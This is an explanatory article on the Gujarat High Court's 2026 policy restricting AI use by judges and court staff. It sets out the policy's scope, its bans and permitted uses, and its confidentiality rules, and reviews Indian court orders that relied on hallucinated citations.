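# The Gujarat High Court's ban on AI in adjudication and judgment drafting

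## What did the Gujarat High Court publish, and whom does it bind?

On 4 April 2026 the High Court of Gujarat, the highest court of a state in western India, published its "Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration". Under clause 3.1, the core rule, AI may play no part, direct or indirect, in deciding a case, and each judge remains personally responsible for every order issued in their name. The ban covers legal reasoning, the drafting of judgments, bail and sentencing. The policy allows AI for legal research, language editing, translation, transcription and case management if a person checks the output. TaxGuru, an Indian website on tax and company law that reproduces the full text, counts it as the second AI policy from an Indian High Court, after Kerala's of July 2025.

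Prasad's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (2026) reports that Justice Vikram Nath of the Supreme Court of India unveiled the policy. He did so at the annual conference of Gujarat's district judges in Ahmedabad. According to the programme in LiveLaw's *Annual Conference Of District Judiciary Judges To Be Held* (2026), about 575 judges were to attend in person and the rest by video link from their districts, with 103 newly appointed civil judges among the participants. The first working session dealt with the AI policy and digital tools.

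The High Court's reasons fit that audience. In clause 1.1 it pointed to a new generation of "techno-savvy" judges entering the lower courts who are inclined to use digital tools, and it warned of gradual over-reliance on AI and a slow loss of public trust. Nath made a similar case in a speech the same day. News Arena's *Judge must be guided by conscience, not algorithms* (2026) reports that he spoke at an event of the state's legal services authority. He argued that AI could help with research, translation and case management, but that adjudication (deciding a dispute by finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving an order) also takes discretion and empathy.

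Nath was Chief Justice of the Gujarat High Court from 2019 to 2021. A press release of the Supreme Court of India (2026), issued a week after the launch, names him as chairperson of the court's eCommittee, which steers the computerisation of Indian courts. Clause 13 makes the policy subject to any direction from that committee.

### The courts and their work

India's courts form a single hierarchy with three tiers. The Supreme Court, at the top, hears appeals from the High Courts and may choose to hear an appeal from any court or tribunal in the country, according to its *Jurisdiction of the Supreme Court*. The 25 High Courts below it each serve one state or a group of states. Each High Court sits above a district judiciary, made up of the trial courts and the first courts of appeal. In India, "judicial officer" normally refers only to judges in this lowest tier, who work under service rules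 much as civil servants do.

Most litigation begins and ends in the district and subordinate courts. In July 2026 India's law minister put the number of pending cases across all three tiers of courts at 56.4 million, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). About 49.8 million of them were in district and subordinate courts, according to Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. Gujarat's backlog is also mostly in its lower courts, which had 1.97 million pending cases in March 2026, compared with about 174,000 in its High Court, according to Gujarat Samachar's *1.74 lakh cases pending in Gujarat High Court* (2026). The state had filled 1,185 of its 1,720 district judge posts by January 2025, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Vacancies in Lower Judiciary* (2025), a written answer given in the upper house of Parliament.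 This suggests roughly 1,660 pending cases per judge, although the two counts are more than a year apart, and a caseload that size gives judges an obvious reason to want drafting software.

Clause 3.1 covers every kind of decision that such a judge makes. A judgment is the court's final decision in a case, with its reasons. An interim order settles a point until then. For example, an injunction may forbid a builder to knock down a disputed wall, or a stay may suspend a government decision. Bail releases an accused person while the criminal case is still running, usually on conditions. In sentencing, the judge fixes a convicted person's punishment within the range the law allows. Judges have wide discretion over bail and sentencing, and a person's liberty depends directly on the result, which helps to explain why the High Court named them separately although the general ban already included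 them.

A High Court both hears appeals from the lower courts and administers them. On appeal, it can reverse a lower judge's decision in a particular case. Its administrative powers include those in Article 227 of the Constitution, which gives each High Court "superintendence" over all courts and tribunals in its territory (India Code, *The Constitution of India*). It may call for reports from them, make general rules for their practice and prescribe the forms in which they keep their records. Article 235 adds control over the district courts, including the posting, promotion and leave of judges below the rank of district judge. The Gujarat High Court issued its AI policy as an administrator, so the policy did not arise from a lawsuit and does not decide any case.

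### What kind of rule it is

The High Court relies on its powers under Articles 225 and 227 of the Constitution (preamble, clause 2). Article 225 preserves the powers that High Courts held before the Constitution took effect in 1950, including the power to make rules of court and regulate their own sittings. It therefore supports the policy mainly within the High Court, while Article 227 supports it in the courts below.

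The preamble also refers to Article 21, which is a fundamental right and not a source of administrative power. It protects people from being deprived of life or personal liberty except under a procedure established by law, and Indian courts have read a right to a fair hearing into it. The High Court presents the policy as a way to secure that right. In a bail hearing, for example, the accused has a claim to be heard by a judge who weighs the arguments, and that claim means little if the judge signs an answer that came from somewhere else.

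General rules that a High Court makes for the lower courts under the second clause of Article 227 need the prior approval of the Governor, the formal head of the state, and may not conflict with existing law. The AI policy mentions no such approval. Two days before its launch, the Gujarat High Court (2026) had used the formal route for another matter, publishing a notification in the state gazette under the heading "Statutory Rules and Orders". The AI policy reads more like a standing instruction than a set of formal rules. It probably rests on the general power of superintendence in the first clause of Article 227, together with the High Court's authority over the people who work for the courts.

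The preamble oddly omits the two articles that most directly support this last authority. Article 229 lets the Chief Justice make the service rules for High Court staff, and Article 235 covers control of the lower judges. This may not matter much in practice, since a court does not lose a power by failing to mention it. But anyone contesting a disciplinary order under the policy would presumably begin with these questions of form.

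The Gujarat High Court published an internal policy, which binds only the people the court can command. *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of public-sector AI instruments from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, classifies it as mandatory and now in force. A statute, by contrast, binds everyone in the territory, and a High Court ruling binds the parties and sets a precedent for the courts below. Under clause 12 of the policy, a violation counts as misconduct and can lead to internal disciplinary proceedings under the service rules, in addition to any liability under ordinary law.

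The policy also ranks below several other sources of law. Under clause 2, it must be read with the Information Technology Act of 2000, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the Contempt of Courts Act of 1971 and the High Court's own rules of 1993. Clause 13 keeps it in force until the High Court revises it, subject to directions from the Supreme Court or its eCommittee and to any policy the legislature issues. The policy has no expiry date or fixed review interval, although one objective in clause 4 is to provide a basis for regular review as the technology develops.

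### The people covered

Clause 5.1 extends the policy to everyone who works within the judicial and administrative framework of the High Court's registry (its administrative office) and the district judiciary. It lists four groups:

- all judicial officers;
- officers and staff of the High Court, permanent or on contract, and those of three allied bodies: the Gujarat State Judicial Academy, which trains judges, the Gujarat High Court Arbitration Centre and the Gujarat State Legal Services Authority, which provides legal aid;
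- legal assistants, interns, trainees and paralegal volunteers engaged with the court;
- clerical, administrative and technical staff of the district judiciary, again permanent or on contract.

The third group matters because legal assistants and interns do much of the reading and note-writing that judges rely on. A rule for judges alone would have left open the most likely way for AI-written text to reach a judgment. Clause 11 closes part of that gap by requiring assistants who use AI to tell the judge.

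The list does not name High Court judges, who are not "judicial officers" in the usual sense and are hardly "staff". Other clauses suggest that they are included. Clause 3.1 makes "each judge" responsible for their orders, and clause 4 sets out boundaries for the use of AI in the High Court as well as the courts below it. On the most natural reading, the ban applies to High Court judges too, though this does not settle whether anyone could discipline them for breaking it. The emphasis is still on the lower courts, as clause 1.1 is headed "Need for an AI Policy for the District Judiciary".

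The policy does not cover lawyers or litigants. Clause 6 defines a "user" as a person covered by clause 5.1, so the policy's duties on users do not apply to them either. An advocate who files a petition written by ChatGPT does not violate the policy, even if the petition cites judgments that do not exist, though the advocate may well face consequences under the law of contempt or the rules of the profession. Clause 6 defines "court document" widely enough to include pleadings and affidavits, which lawyers write, but the definition does not regulate how lawyers prepare them. It serves the confidentiality rules, which bar court personnel from pasting such documents into a public chatbot.

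The policy also does not cover officials who decide disputes outside the courts. Article 227 extends to tribunals, but clause 5.1 does not mention them, and it leaves out government departments that issue quasi-judicial orders. In a case from August 2026, a state tax officer admitted that he had used AI to draft an order and had relied on non-existent and irrelevant judgments, as Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* reported. The AI policy was more than four months old by then, but it placed no duty on him. Two High Court judges instead directed the tax authorities to follow a separate set of instructions on AI, dated two days before the judgment, and warned that a violation would be contempt of court.

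### The work, the devices and the software

For those it binds, the policy covers all court-related work, including hearings, case management, registry functions, administration and research, on court premises or elsewhere (clause 5.2). Clause 5.3 applies it to any device used for that work, including court computers and personal phones and laptops. It also covers cloud services, mobile apps, browser extensions and programs that call an AI system through an interface in the background. A judge who takes a file home and opens a chatbot on a private tablet is therefore covered.

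Clause 5.4's list of AI systems includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok. It also includes legal research platforms with AI features, machine translation, speech-to-text transcription, automatic summarising, predictive tools such as those for risk assessment or scheduling, and any AI function built into word processors, spreadsheets and email programs.

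This last item makes it hard to do office work outside the policy. Common word processors now offer to rewrite a sentence or summarise a document, and a typist can accept such a suggestion without thinking of it as AI. Whether the policy allows a covered tool depends on how it is used. Clause 7 allows a judge to have the software correct spelling mistakes in a finished draft, but clause 3.1 bans having it write the paragraph on why bail should be refused, even though both functions may be in the same menu.

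Most of the chatbots on the list run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns statistical patterns of language from a very large collection of text. It produces an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. The result is fluent prose on almost any subject, but also what clause 6 defines as hallucination, which is plausible output that is false or made up, such as a reference to a judgment that no court ever gave. Legal citations are especially prone to hallucination because the party names, year, volume and page follow a regular form that a model can reproduce whether or not the case exists. Clause 10 therefore forbids court personnel from treating correct formatting as evidence that a citation is real.

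Clause 6 defines three more terms. "AI-generated content" is anything that an AI system produced entirely or substantially, even if a person edited it afterwards. A "public AI tool" is one open to the general public whose operator may store what users type, train models on it or disclose it to others. An "enterprise" tool is a privately deployed system under a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. The same model can be either a public or an enterprise tool, depending on the terms on which the court obtains it.

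## How was AI already used in Indian courts, and what had gone wrong?

By April 2026 Indian courts were already using AI to translate judgments, search case law and transcribe speech. Several of these tools belong to the e-Courts project, a national programme to computerise the courts that began in 2007. Its third phase started in 2023. *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), written at the Supreme Court's Centre for Research and Planning, puts the budget for this phase at 72.1 billion rupees and lists AI among the technologies it should fund. An overview by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, as at March 2026, found that Indian courts used AI mainly to save time on routine tasks.

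### Translation, research and transcription

India's trial courts hear cases in regional languages, but the higher courts work mostly in English, so many litigants cannot read the rulings that affect them. The Supreme Court therefore introduced SUVAS, translation software trained on legal texts. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, it helped translate about 36,000 Supreme Court judgments into 19 Indian languages in 2023. High Courts run smaller programmes. AI tools and advocates have together translated 1,875 judgments into Telugu, according to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

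The research aids come closer to a judge's own work. The Supreme Court's SUPACE portal extracts the facts and likely precedents from a case record and produces summaries and editable drafts. LegRAA, a generative system, draws on more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments to prepare briefs, summaries arranged by issue and lists of precedents. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* notes that neither the judge nor the parties can tell why SUPACE ranked some precedents above others. A judge could therefore confirm that every suggested case is real and still miss a relevant one that the software left out.

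The Supreme Court has also used automatic transcription in constitutional cases since 2023. The text appears on screens in the courtroom and later on the court's website. The stakes are different in trial courts, where the transcript of a witness's testimony becomes part of the evidence. From 1 November 2025, Kerala's High Court required all the courts below it to record witness depositions with Adalat.AI, a start-up's speech-to-text tool. If the tool failed, judges could use only a substitute vetted by the High Court's IT directorate, which kept sensitive audio away from unapproved services.

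Two days after Kerala's deadline, Andhra Pradesh began a pilot of the same tool in the courts of junior civil judges in several districts. A later circular, the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Mandatory use of the Adalat.AI Platform for recording of court proceedings*, made the tool compulsory in the district judiciary for recording evidence and for dictating orders and judgments. The software transcribes what the judge dictates, so AI can help produce a judgment without composing any of it.

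Neither Bhaskar and colleagues nor Global Voices gives an error rate for any of these tools. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that machine translation of legal texts can mislead, and they want a qualified person to check it. The missing error rates matter most for depositions. If the software drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, an appeal court will read the opposite of what the witness said. However, the witness and both lawyers may notice the mistake at once because they have just heard the answer. An invented precedent is harder to catch because someone has to look it up.

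### Orders that cited invented judgments

Some judges also used chatbots that no court had chosen. A judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court consulted ChatGPT for a bail order in 2023, and in January 2025 another judge, working on a property dispute, asked it how a type of satellite positioning works. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this use as limited and cautious, and say it did not extend to substantive decisions. That description is hard to reconcile with a case they report in their next chapter, in which a trial judge in Karnataka used generative AI to draft parts of a judgment, and the judgment cited precedents that did not exist.

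Bhaskar and colleagues also report that the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals in tax cases, had to recall an order because it relied on fictitious rulings. They cite press reports on the two cases from February and March 2025, and the Karnataka report said the state's High Court had proposed action against the judge. They do not say who noticed either error. Lawyers had the same problem. According to Global Voices, the Delhi High Court let a group of homebuyers withdraw a petition after invented citations were found in it.

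News On AIR's *Supreme Court assures Judges exercising “Utmost Caution” on use of AI* (2025) reported that Chief Justice of India Surya Kant said in December 2025 that judges were using AI with great caution and would not let it overpower their decisions. About ten weeks before his statement, the Andhra Pradesh High Court had asked a trial judge in Vijayawada to account for four rulings that nobody could find.

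The Vijayawada case was an ordinary land dispute. The court had sent an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site on the court's behalf, to identify the property. The defendants accused the commissioner of colluding with the other side and asked the court to strike out the commissioner's report. A junior civil judge refused on 19 August 2025, citing four precedents. One was dated 1071, perhaps a typo for 1971.

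The defendants' lawyer told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that he could not trace the rulings by citation or by the names of the parties. The court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025* gives the judge's explanation that she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed its references were genuine and put them in the order in good faith. She searched the law journals and official databases only after the High Court's query, and found none of them.

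Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari accepted her report and, on 21 January 2026, let her order stand. He reasoned that an invented citation does not invalidate a decision if the judge has applied the correct law correctly to the facts. In his view, a higher court should intervene only if the false ruling led the judge to the wrong law or the wrong result. This reasoning has some merit, since the other party had done nothing wrong and a fresh hearing would take up everyone's time. But the losing side should also be able to learn from a judgment's reasons why it lost, and the reasons given to these defendants cited four authorities that did not exist.

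They took the case to the Supreme Court of India, where Justices Pamidighantam Sri Narasimha and Alok Aradhe issued an order on 27 February 2026 in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr*. The justices said that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but "would be a misconduct", and that legal consequences would follow. They also stopped the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report for the time being, sent notices to the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, and appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist the court.

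In their order, the two Supreme Court judges stated a principle at the opening of a case they still intended to examine, and made no finding against the trial judge herself. The German broadcaster DW went slightly further than the order when it reported that the court had not treated the matter as an honest mistake.

Gujarat had its own example that same week. CAalley's *Gujarat HC flags AI-generated case law in GST order* (2026), a news item dated 25 February, describes a case about a central goods and services tax official's September 2025 order against a company, Marhabba Overseas. The company's counsel checked the authorities behind four passages of the order, and TaxGuru's *Marhabba Overseas Private Limited Vs Union of India & Ors* reproduces the results. A ruling attributed to the Madras High Court came from Jharkhand and had gone in the taxpayer's favour. Another, which the official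 attributed to the Gujarat High Court itself and cited on the right to a fair hearing, was a Supreme Court decision on the meaning of a manufacturing process.

The High Court inferred from the errors that the official had apparently followed AI-generated citations without reading the judgments, whereas the Vijayawada judge had admitted using an AI tool. The court granted the company interim relief and said that officials who decide disputes needed some directions on citing case law. It returned to that subject in August 2026, in the tax-officer case that Bar and Bench reported.

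Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* reports that on 26 March 2026 the Supreme Court said non-existent AI-generated judgments had become a problem of epidemic proportions, in India and worldwide. The case involved a litigant's written submissions. The Bombay High Court had suspected chatbot use because the submissions contained green tick marks, bullet points and repetition, and relied on a case without providing a citation or a copy. The Gujarat policy followed nine days after the Supreme Court's remark.

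Another faulty order dates from 28 August 2024, when the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai, which handles corporate insolvency, opened proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The order cited six precedents that nobody could properly match to the law reports. An appeal tribunal upheld it in September 2025 and repeated all six citations. Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment* reported that counsel for a suspended director of the company raised the problem at the Supreme Court.

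Narasimha and Aradhe then checked the citations themselves. The Supreme Court of India's 2 July judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) found that three did not exist. Two more led to real judgments that did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The sixth combined a real citation with the wrong case name and a paragraph that did not exist. The bank stated on affidavit that its lawyers had not supplied these authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

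The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions and sent the case back. It held that a decision relying on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the Andhra Pradesh High Court's ruling in January. The judges' wording on personal fault, however, differed from February's. They called it misconduct for an advocate to cite fake judgments without verifying them, but "a serious lapse" for a judge to rely on them.

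In the Vijayawada, Marhabba and Essel cases, a lawyer for the losing side found the error. Other cases have probably gone unnoticed, because a litigant who has no lawyer, or whose lawyer does not look up citations, may never learn that an order relies on authorities that do not exist.

### How often legal AI tools get the law wrong

These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate. That would also require knowing how many orders judges have prepared with AI without error, and judges who use a chatbot successfully have little reason to disclose it.

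Bhaskar and colleagues instead cite a 2024 study by Stanford University's RegLab, which tested research products from commercial legal publishers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more than 34% of the time. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because AI models have improved greatly since 2024. Even without that improvement, they would be a poor guide to research in Indian law, because the products were made for lawyers in other countries. Incorrect answers also include many errors other than invented cases.

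Bhaskar and colleagues explain why a legal publisher's research product can still make errors, even with a large collection of real judgments behind it. A model can contradict the text a user has given it, or produce a statement that does not follow from its sources. A judge who asks for a summary of counsel's arguments may therefore get a fluent account of something counsel never argued, with no fake citation to reveal the error.

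They also cite a theoretical paper from 2024, which concluded that every computable LLM must hallucinate. Errors therefore cannot be eliminated, but they could still be rare, and a tool that rarely made them could save a careful judge a good deal of time. Even rare errors would add up in Gujarat's lower courts, where nearly two million cases are pending. If judges put one question to a research tool in each case, and one answer in a thousand was wrong, they would receive nearly 2,000 wrong answers.

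### The Supreme Court's white paper

The *White Paper on AI* came out in November 2025, four months after Kerala's policy and about five months before Gujarat's. Its recommendations are fairly permissive. Bhaskar and colleagues would let courts use AI for translation, transcription, scheduling, summaries, document templates and the calculation of interest and damages, as long as people check the output and judges keep the final decision. They also see a role for AI in analysing the performance of judicial officers.

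Most of their proposals concern institutions. They want courts to have an AI ethics committee, with at least one technical expert, that reviews systems before anyone adopts them. They prefer in-house tools to public ones. They also want courts to record every use of AI, including the tool, the task and the human check. They recommend a written policy that defines whom it covers, what those people must do and what happens if they don't comply. Gujarat's policy defines all three.

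Bhaskar and colleagues advise individual users not to ask one generative tool to verify another's output, and not to use LLMs in place of reliable sources for legal research. They also list likely signs of AI-written text, such as unfamiliar cases and odd citation styles. A reader who knew these signs might have questioned the year 1071 in the Vijayawada order. But they would not have helped with the Essel order, where some citations were correct and only the quoted paragraphs were false. A reader has to open the judgment to discover this, so clause 10 of the Gujarat policy requires a check against the full text.

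The paper's own footnotes show how easily AI tools enter legal work. Several of the links carry a tag that identifies ChatGPT as their source, which suggests that someone used the chatbot to look for material. That is fine if a person then checks what it finds. But one footnote dates a news report about a High Court's use of ChatGPT to October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was available to the public. A person may well have made this error, but checking is meant to catch such errors.

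### The High Court's reasons

In the preamble and clauses 1.1 and 1.2 of the text reproduced by TaxGuru, the Gujarat High Court gives its reasons for restricting AI. It fears over-reliance, "less use of human mind", hidden bias, breaches of confidentiality, and damage to public trust and judicial independence. Clause 1.2 cites fictitious judgments that have led to findings of misconduct in India and elsewhere, but names no case. The court concludes that "even marginal expansion invites unacceptable peril". In the preamble, however, it says that AI with proper safeguards can improve the speed and quality of justice.

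The evidence for these fears is uneven. Court records document the fictitious judgments, several of which came from judges or officials who decide cases every day. Over-reliance is harder to establish. The Vijayawada judge trusted a tool too much the first time she used it, which differs from the gradual decline the High Court describes in clause 1.1. On over-reliance, Bhaskar and colleagues cite a review of research on students who used AI dialogue systems. Students may lose skills in ways that experienced judges do not, although the newly appointed judges the High Court worries about are presumably somewhere in between.

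Their main court example of bias is *State v. Loomis*, an American case about a risk score in sentencing. On confidentiality, they describe a company whose employee uploaded its source code to a generative AI platform in 2023. They report no such leak from an Indian court, but a case file that names a rape victim or a child could easily be exposed the same way, and the harm would be hard to undo. The Andhra Pradesh High Court argued, plausibly but without offering any measurement, that fake authorities breed mistrust of the legal profession and the courts.

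These failures are strong evidence for a duty to verify citations, but weaker evidence for a ban on AI drafting. The Vijayawada judge used AI for research, which the policy permits. In the Marhabba and Essel orders, the proven faults are also in the authorities cited, though AI may have written more of those orders than anyone has established. The Karnataka case is the only one in which Bhaskar and colleagues say a judge had AI draft part of a judgment. The High Court defends the ban on drafting mainly on principle, holding in clause 1.2 that weighing evidence and giving reasons belong exclusively to the human mind.

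## What does the policy forbid, and what does it allow?

The ban on drafting is one of eleven in clause 8, all of which apply "notwithstanding any other provision" of the policy. Clause 7 lists the uses the High Court permits, subject to the confidentiality rules in clause 9 and the checks in clause 10. In the text that TaxGuru reproduces, some of the permissions are hard to reconcile with the bans, though each is fairly clear on its own.

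| Task | Rule | Condition or extent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding bail, sentences, interim orders or judgments | Banned (8.1) | Covers direct and indirect use |
| Shaping a judge's findings | Banned (8.2) | Applies if the influence is substantial |
| Sorting evidence or summarising testimony | Banned (8.3) | No exception |
| Composing a judgment | Banned (8.4) | Even if a judge reviews the text |
| Drafting, correcting or summarising office notes | Banned (8.9) | No exception |
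| Writing notices and circulars | Allowed (7.1) | Public information only |
| Legal research | Allowed (7.2) | The user checks results against the full text |
| Polishing a judge's draft | Allowed (7.3) | The legal analysis stays entirely the judge's |
| Outlining a judgment | Allowed (7.3) | The judge reviews and rewrites it |
| Translating documents | Allowed (7.4) | A translator or a judge who knows the language checks it |
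| Transcribing hearings | Allowed (7.4) | The judicial officer certifies the transcript |
| Scheduling and allocating cases | Allowed (7.5) | Anonymised metadata only |

### The bans

Clause 8.1 repeats the core rule of clause 3.1 almost word for word. Both clauses bar AI from any direct or indirect part in applying the law, interpreting facts, weighing arguments or fixing anyone's rights and liabilities. A judge would give AI a direct part by asking a chatbot whether to release an accused person, and an indirect part by considering a program's score of the risk that the accused will flee. The clause probably also bars a judge from using a chatbot to calculate compensation for a road accident, since the amount is a liability. The Supreme Court's white paper would allow that use.

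Clause 3.1 bans "substantive order drafting", but clause 8.1 omits "substantive" and bans "order drafting". Read literally, clause 8.1 covers even a two-line order that moves a hearing to next month.

Clause 8.2 prohibits using AI to determine or "substantially influence" a finding of fact, a finding of law or the operative order, which is the part of a judgment that states what must now happen. This can apply even if AI wrote none of the judgment. Suppose a judge cannot decide whether a tenant received a notice to leave, describes the evidence to a chatbot and finds its answer convincing. Even if the judge then writes the whole judgment alone, the finding about the notice came from AI. The policy does not define "substantially", and judges may not know how much a suggestion influenced them.

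Clause 8.3 forbids using AI to sort, classify or organise evidence, filter it for relevance, assess credibility or summarise testimony. In a land dispute, for example, a clerk may not use AI to put 300 pages of sale deeds and tax receipts in order, and a judge may not use it to summarise a witness's four days of testimony. Of all the policy's bans, this one probably rules out the largest time saving for judges, because reading the record is a large part of the work in a long trial.

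The High Court gives no separate reason for barring AI summaries of evidence, although clause 1.1 lists "evidence evaluation" alongside decision-making as work in which technology must never be used. One good reason is that a summary has to leave something out, and the case may depend on a small contradiction between a witness's testimony on the first day and on the third. The Supreme Court's SUPACE portal, by contrast, summarises case records.

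Under clause 8.4, nobody may use AI to "author, generate, or substantially compose" a judgment, a final order or a binding ruling, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". For example, a judge would violate the clause by deciding a boundary dispute, giving a chatbot the outcome and reasons, and having it write the judgment, even if the judge then checked every line and corrected the mistakes. Clause 7 permits AI transcription of hearings but does not mention dictation software, which Andhra Pradesh requires in its lower courts. Such software is probably allowed in Gujarat too, since it composes nothing, but a cautious judge might want written confirmation.

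Clause 8.7 addresses the fault in the Vijayawada order. Court personnel must confirm any citation or statutory provision from an AI tool in an authoritative source before using it, so a judge who checks only after a lawyer objects has broken the rule. The clause lists the Supreme Court's website, official gazettes and three services that publish Indian case law (AIJEL, SCC Online and AIR).

Clause 8.6 prohibits court personnel from using AI to fabricate, embellish or alter evidence. The wording is broad enough to cover both forgery and well-meant changes, such as running a blurred security-camera image through a program that guesses the missing detail. Clause 8.8 bars anyone from sharing, without a judge's permission, AI text that imitates that judge's official reasoning or language. An intern who asks a chatbot for a bail order in a particular judge's style and shares it around the office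 as a joke would violate Clause 8.8.

Clause 8.9 bars staff from using AI to draft, correct or summarise an office note or submission, a restriction that has little to do with judging. An office note is an internal paper in which staff set out the facts of a matter and propose what a senior officer should do. A clerk writing one about a broken air conditioner, for example, cannot use AI to fix the grammar. The High Court does not explain why the ban is so broad. It may have considered that some notes affect cases, for instance by telling a judge that an appeal was filed late, and that a busy officer may act on a note without opening the file.

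Clause 8.10 forbids anyone from accessing AI tools with court credentials on a personal device in a way that bypasses the High Court's security protocols. Clause 8.11 bans any use of AI that violates a law or rule.

### The permitted uses

Prasad sets out the permissions under the five headings of clause 7. Under the first, administration, the IT department may use AI to write code, and staff may use it for presentations and templates in internal training. Staff may also use it to draft or improve circulars and notices if the information is already public. This condition rules out, for example, a circular about a complaint against a named clerk.

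The permission for legal research is much wider. Under clause 7.2, judges and staff may use AI to find and analyse judgments, identify precedents and interpret statutes. They may also use it to extract a judgment's *ratio decidendi*, the reasoning that decided the case and must be followed by lower courts. The clause also covers "any preparatory intellectual work supporting adjudication". A judge considering an appeal filed 40 days late could ask AI for the leading cases on when a court may excuse a delay and the principle in each. AI may also compare texts, for example to show what an amendment changed in a statute.

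The judge must then compare the results with approved law journals. An AI-made list of cases is a starting point and does not replace a full search in AIJEL, SCC Online or AIR, which can find relevant cases that the software left out.

Clause 7.3 lets judges use AI to correct spelling and grammar in their own draft orders and judgments, and to improve the language, structure and clarity, provided the legal analysis and reasoning remain entirely their own. For example, AI may make a paragraph on why a landlord's notice was invalid easier to read, but it may not supply the reason. The clause also allows AI to produce an outline for a judgment, perhaps with headings for the facts, the issues, each side's arguments and the findings. The judge must fully review and rewrite the outline.

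Clause 7.4 covers translation and transcription. A qualified translator, or a judge who knows the language, must verify a translation before anyone relies on it. The judicial officer must review and certify a transcript before use. These checks use up some of the time the software saves, since a careful judge certifying the transcript of a three-hour hearing may have to listen to parts of it again. The policy has no rule on keeping the audio, which would be needed to settle a later dispute over a word.

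Clause 7.5, on case management, allows AI to help schedule hearings and prepare the cause list, the list of cases a court will hear on a given day. AI may also suggest how to distribute cases fairly among judges. For these tasks, it may use only anonymised metadata, which is data without names, such as case type, complexity, workload and the rate at which judges finish cases. The software could use the fact that a civil appeal is four years old and of medium complexity, but not that a local politician brought it.

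Keeping the names out makes it harder to steer a case towards a friendly judge. But in a small court, the type of case and the year of filing may be enough to identify it, and the policy sets no standard for anonymisation.

The clause also allows AI to extract metadata for the registry and to produce statistical reports from the Case Information System, the software courts use to log cases. In July 2026 the High Court set up a permanent in-house unit for data analysis, according to LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Establishes Statistical And Data Analysis Unit* (2026), so this work may grow.

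Clause 3 adds conditions to all these uses. A qualified officer must review AI output before anyone acts on it, files it or publishes it, so scheduling software may not send a hearing notice by itself. Users must also understand what a tool can and cannot do before using it. The High Court promises regular training through the state's judicial academy, but the policy sets no test or minimum number of hours.

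### What may enter an AI tool

Clause 8.5 bars court personnel from entering five kinds of information into a public AI tool:

- names, addresses and other details that identify parties, witnesses or advocates;
- details of pending proceedings and unreported orders;
- privileged communications, such as a client's letters to a lawyer, and confidential legal strategies;
- sensitive personal data, including health, financial, biometric and caste information;
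- evidence and documents from a case file.

Clause 9.2 further restricts public tools to administrative tasks and general research unconnected to a particular case. A judge may ask a free chatbot when Indian courts excuse a late appeal, but may not ask whether one appellant's illness and lost paperwork are a good excuse, even without naming the appellant. The clause makes an exception for court documents that are already public, such as published judgments, although these usually name the parties and clause 8.5 has no matching exception.

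Under clause 9.3, court personnel may use an enterprise tool for a wider range of the tasks in clause 7 once the High Court has approved it. Approval requires a formal agreement that forbids the provider to train models on the court's inputs or disclose them to others. A judge's own paid subscription does not qualify, even if the provider promises not to train on the data, because the High Court has not approved it.

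Much of clause 7 depends on such approvals. Polishing a draft judgment, translating a filed affidavit or transcribing a hearing means giving the software details of a pending case, which rules out public tools. A judge who has only a free chatbot may therefore use it for little beyond general legal questions and public notices. The policy doesn't name any approved tools or include a procedure for approving them.

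Clause 9.3 forbids entering certain information even into an approved tool: the identities of witnesses in pending criminal cases, anything under a court's confidentiality order, and biometric, health or other "Special Category Personal Data". This affects many ordinary trials. A court may not use AI to translate the medical report in an assault case or the disability certificate in a compensation claim. Witnesses normally give their names before they testify, so a criminal court that wanted an AI transcript would have to start the software after that point, and would still risk a lawyer using the name.

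Under Clause 9.4, users may process personal data with AI only for the purposes for which the court collected it. For example, a registry that holds litigants' phone numbers to send them hearing dates could not feed those numbers into an AI program that looks for people who sue often.

### The data protection law

The policy refers to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act for the meaning of "sensitive" and "special category" data, but the Act defines neither term. Section 2 of India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual and has no separate class for sensitive data. The Act mentions "sensitivity" only in section 10, as one factor the government considers when deciding which organisations should have extra duties.

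Nath and Dhar point out in *An Analysis of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act* that an earlier bill, from 2019, did define sensitive personal data. An article from Chambers, the legal directory, suggests that readers could take the term's meaning from the earlier bills, India's 2011 rules or the European Union's data protection regulation.

The gap hardly matters for health and biometric data, because the policy lists both. But clause 9.3 does not list financial or caste data, so whether a bank statement or a caste certificate may go into an approved tool depends on the definition a judge borrows. The 2011 rules are the best source for a definition because they are Indian law now, though they will remain in force only until 13 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *FAQs on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and Rules*.

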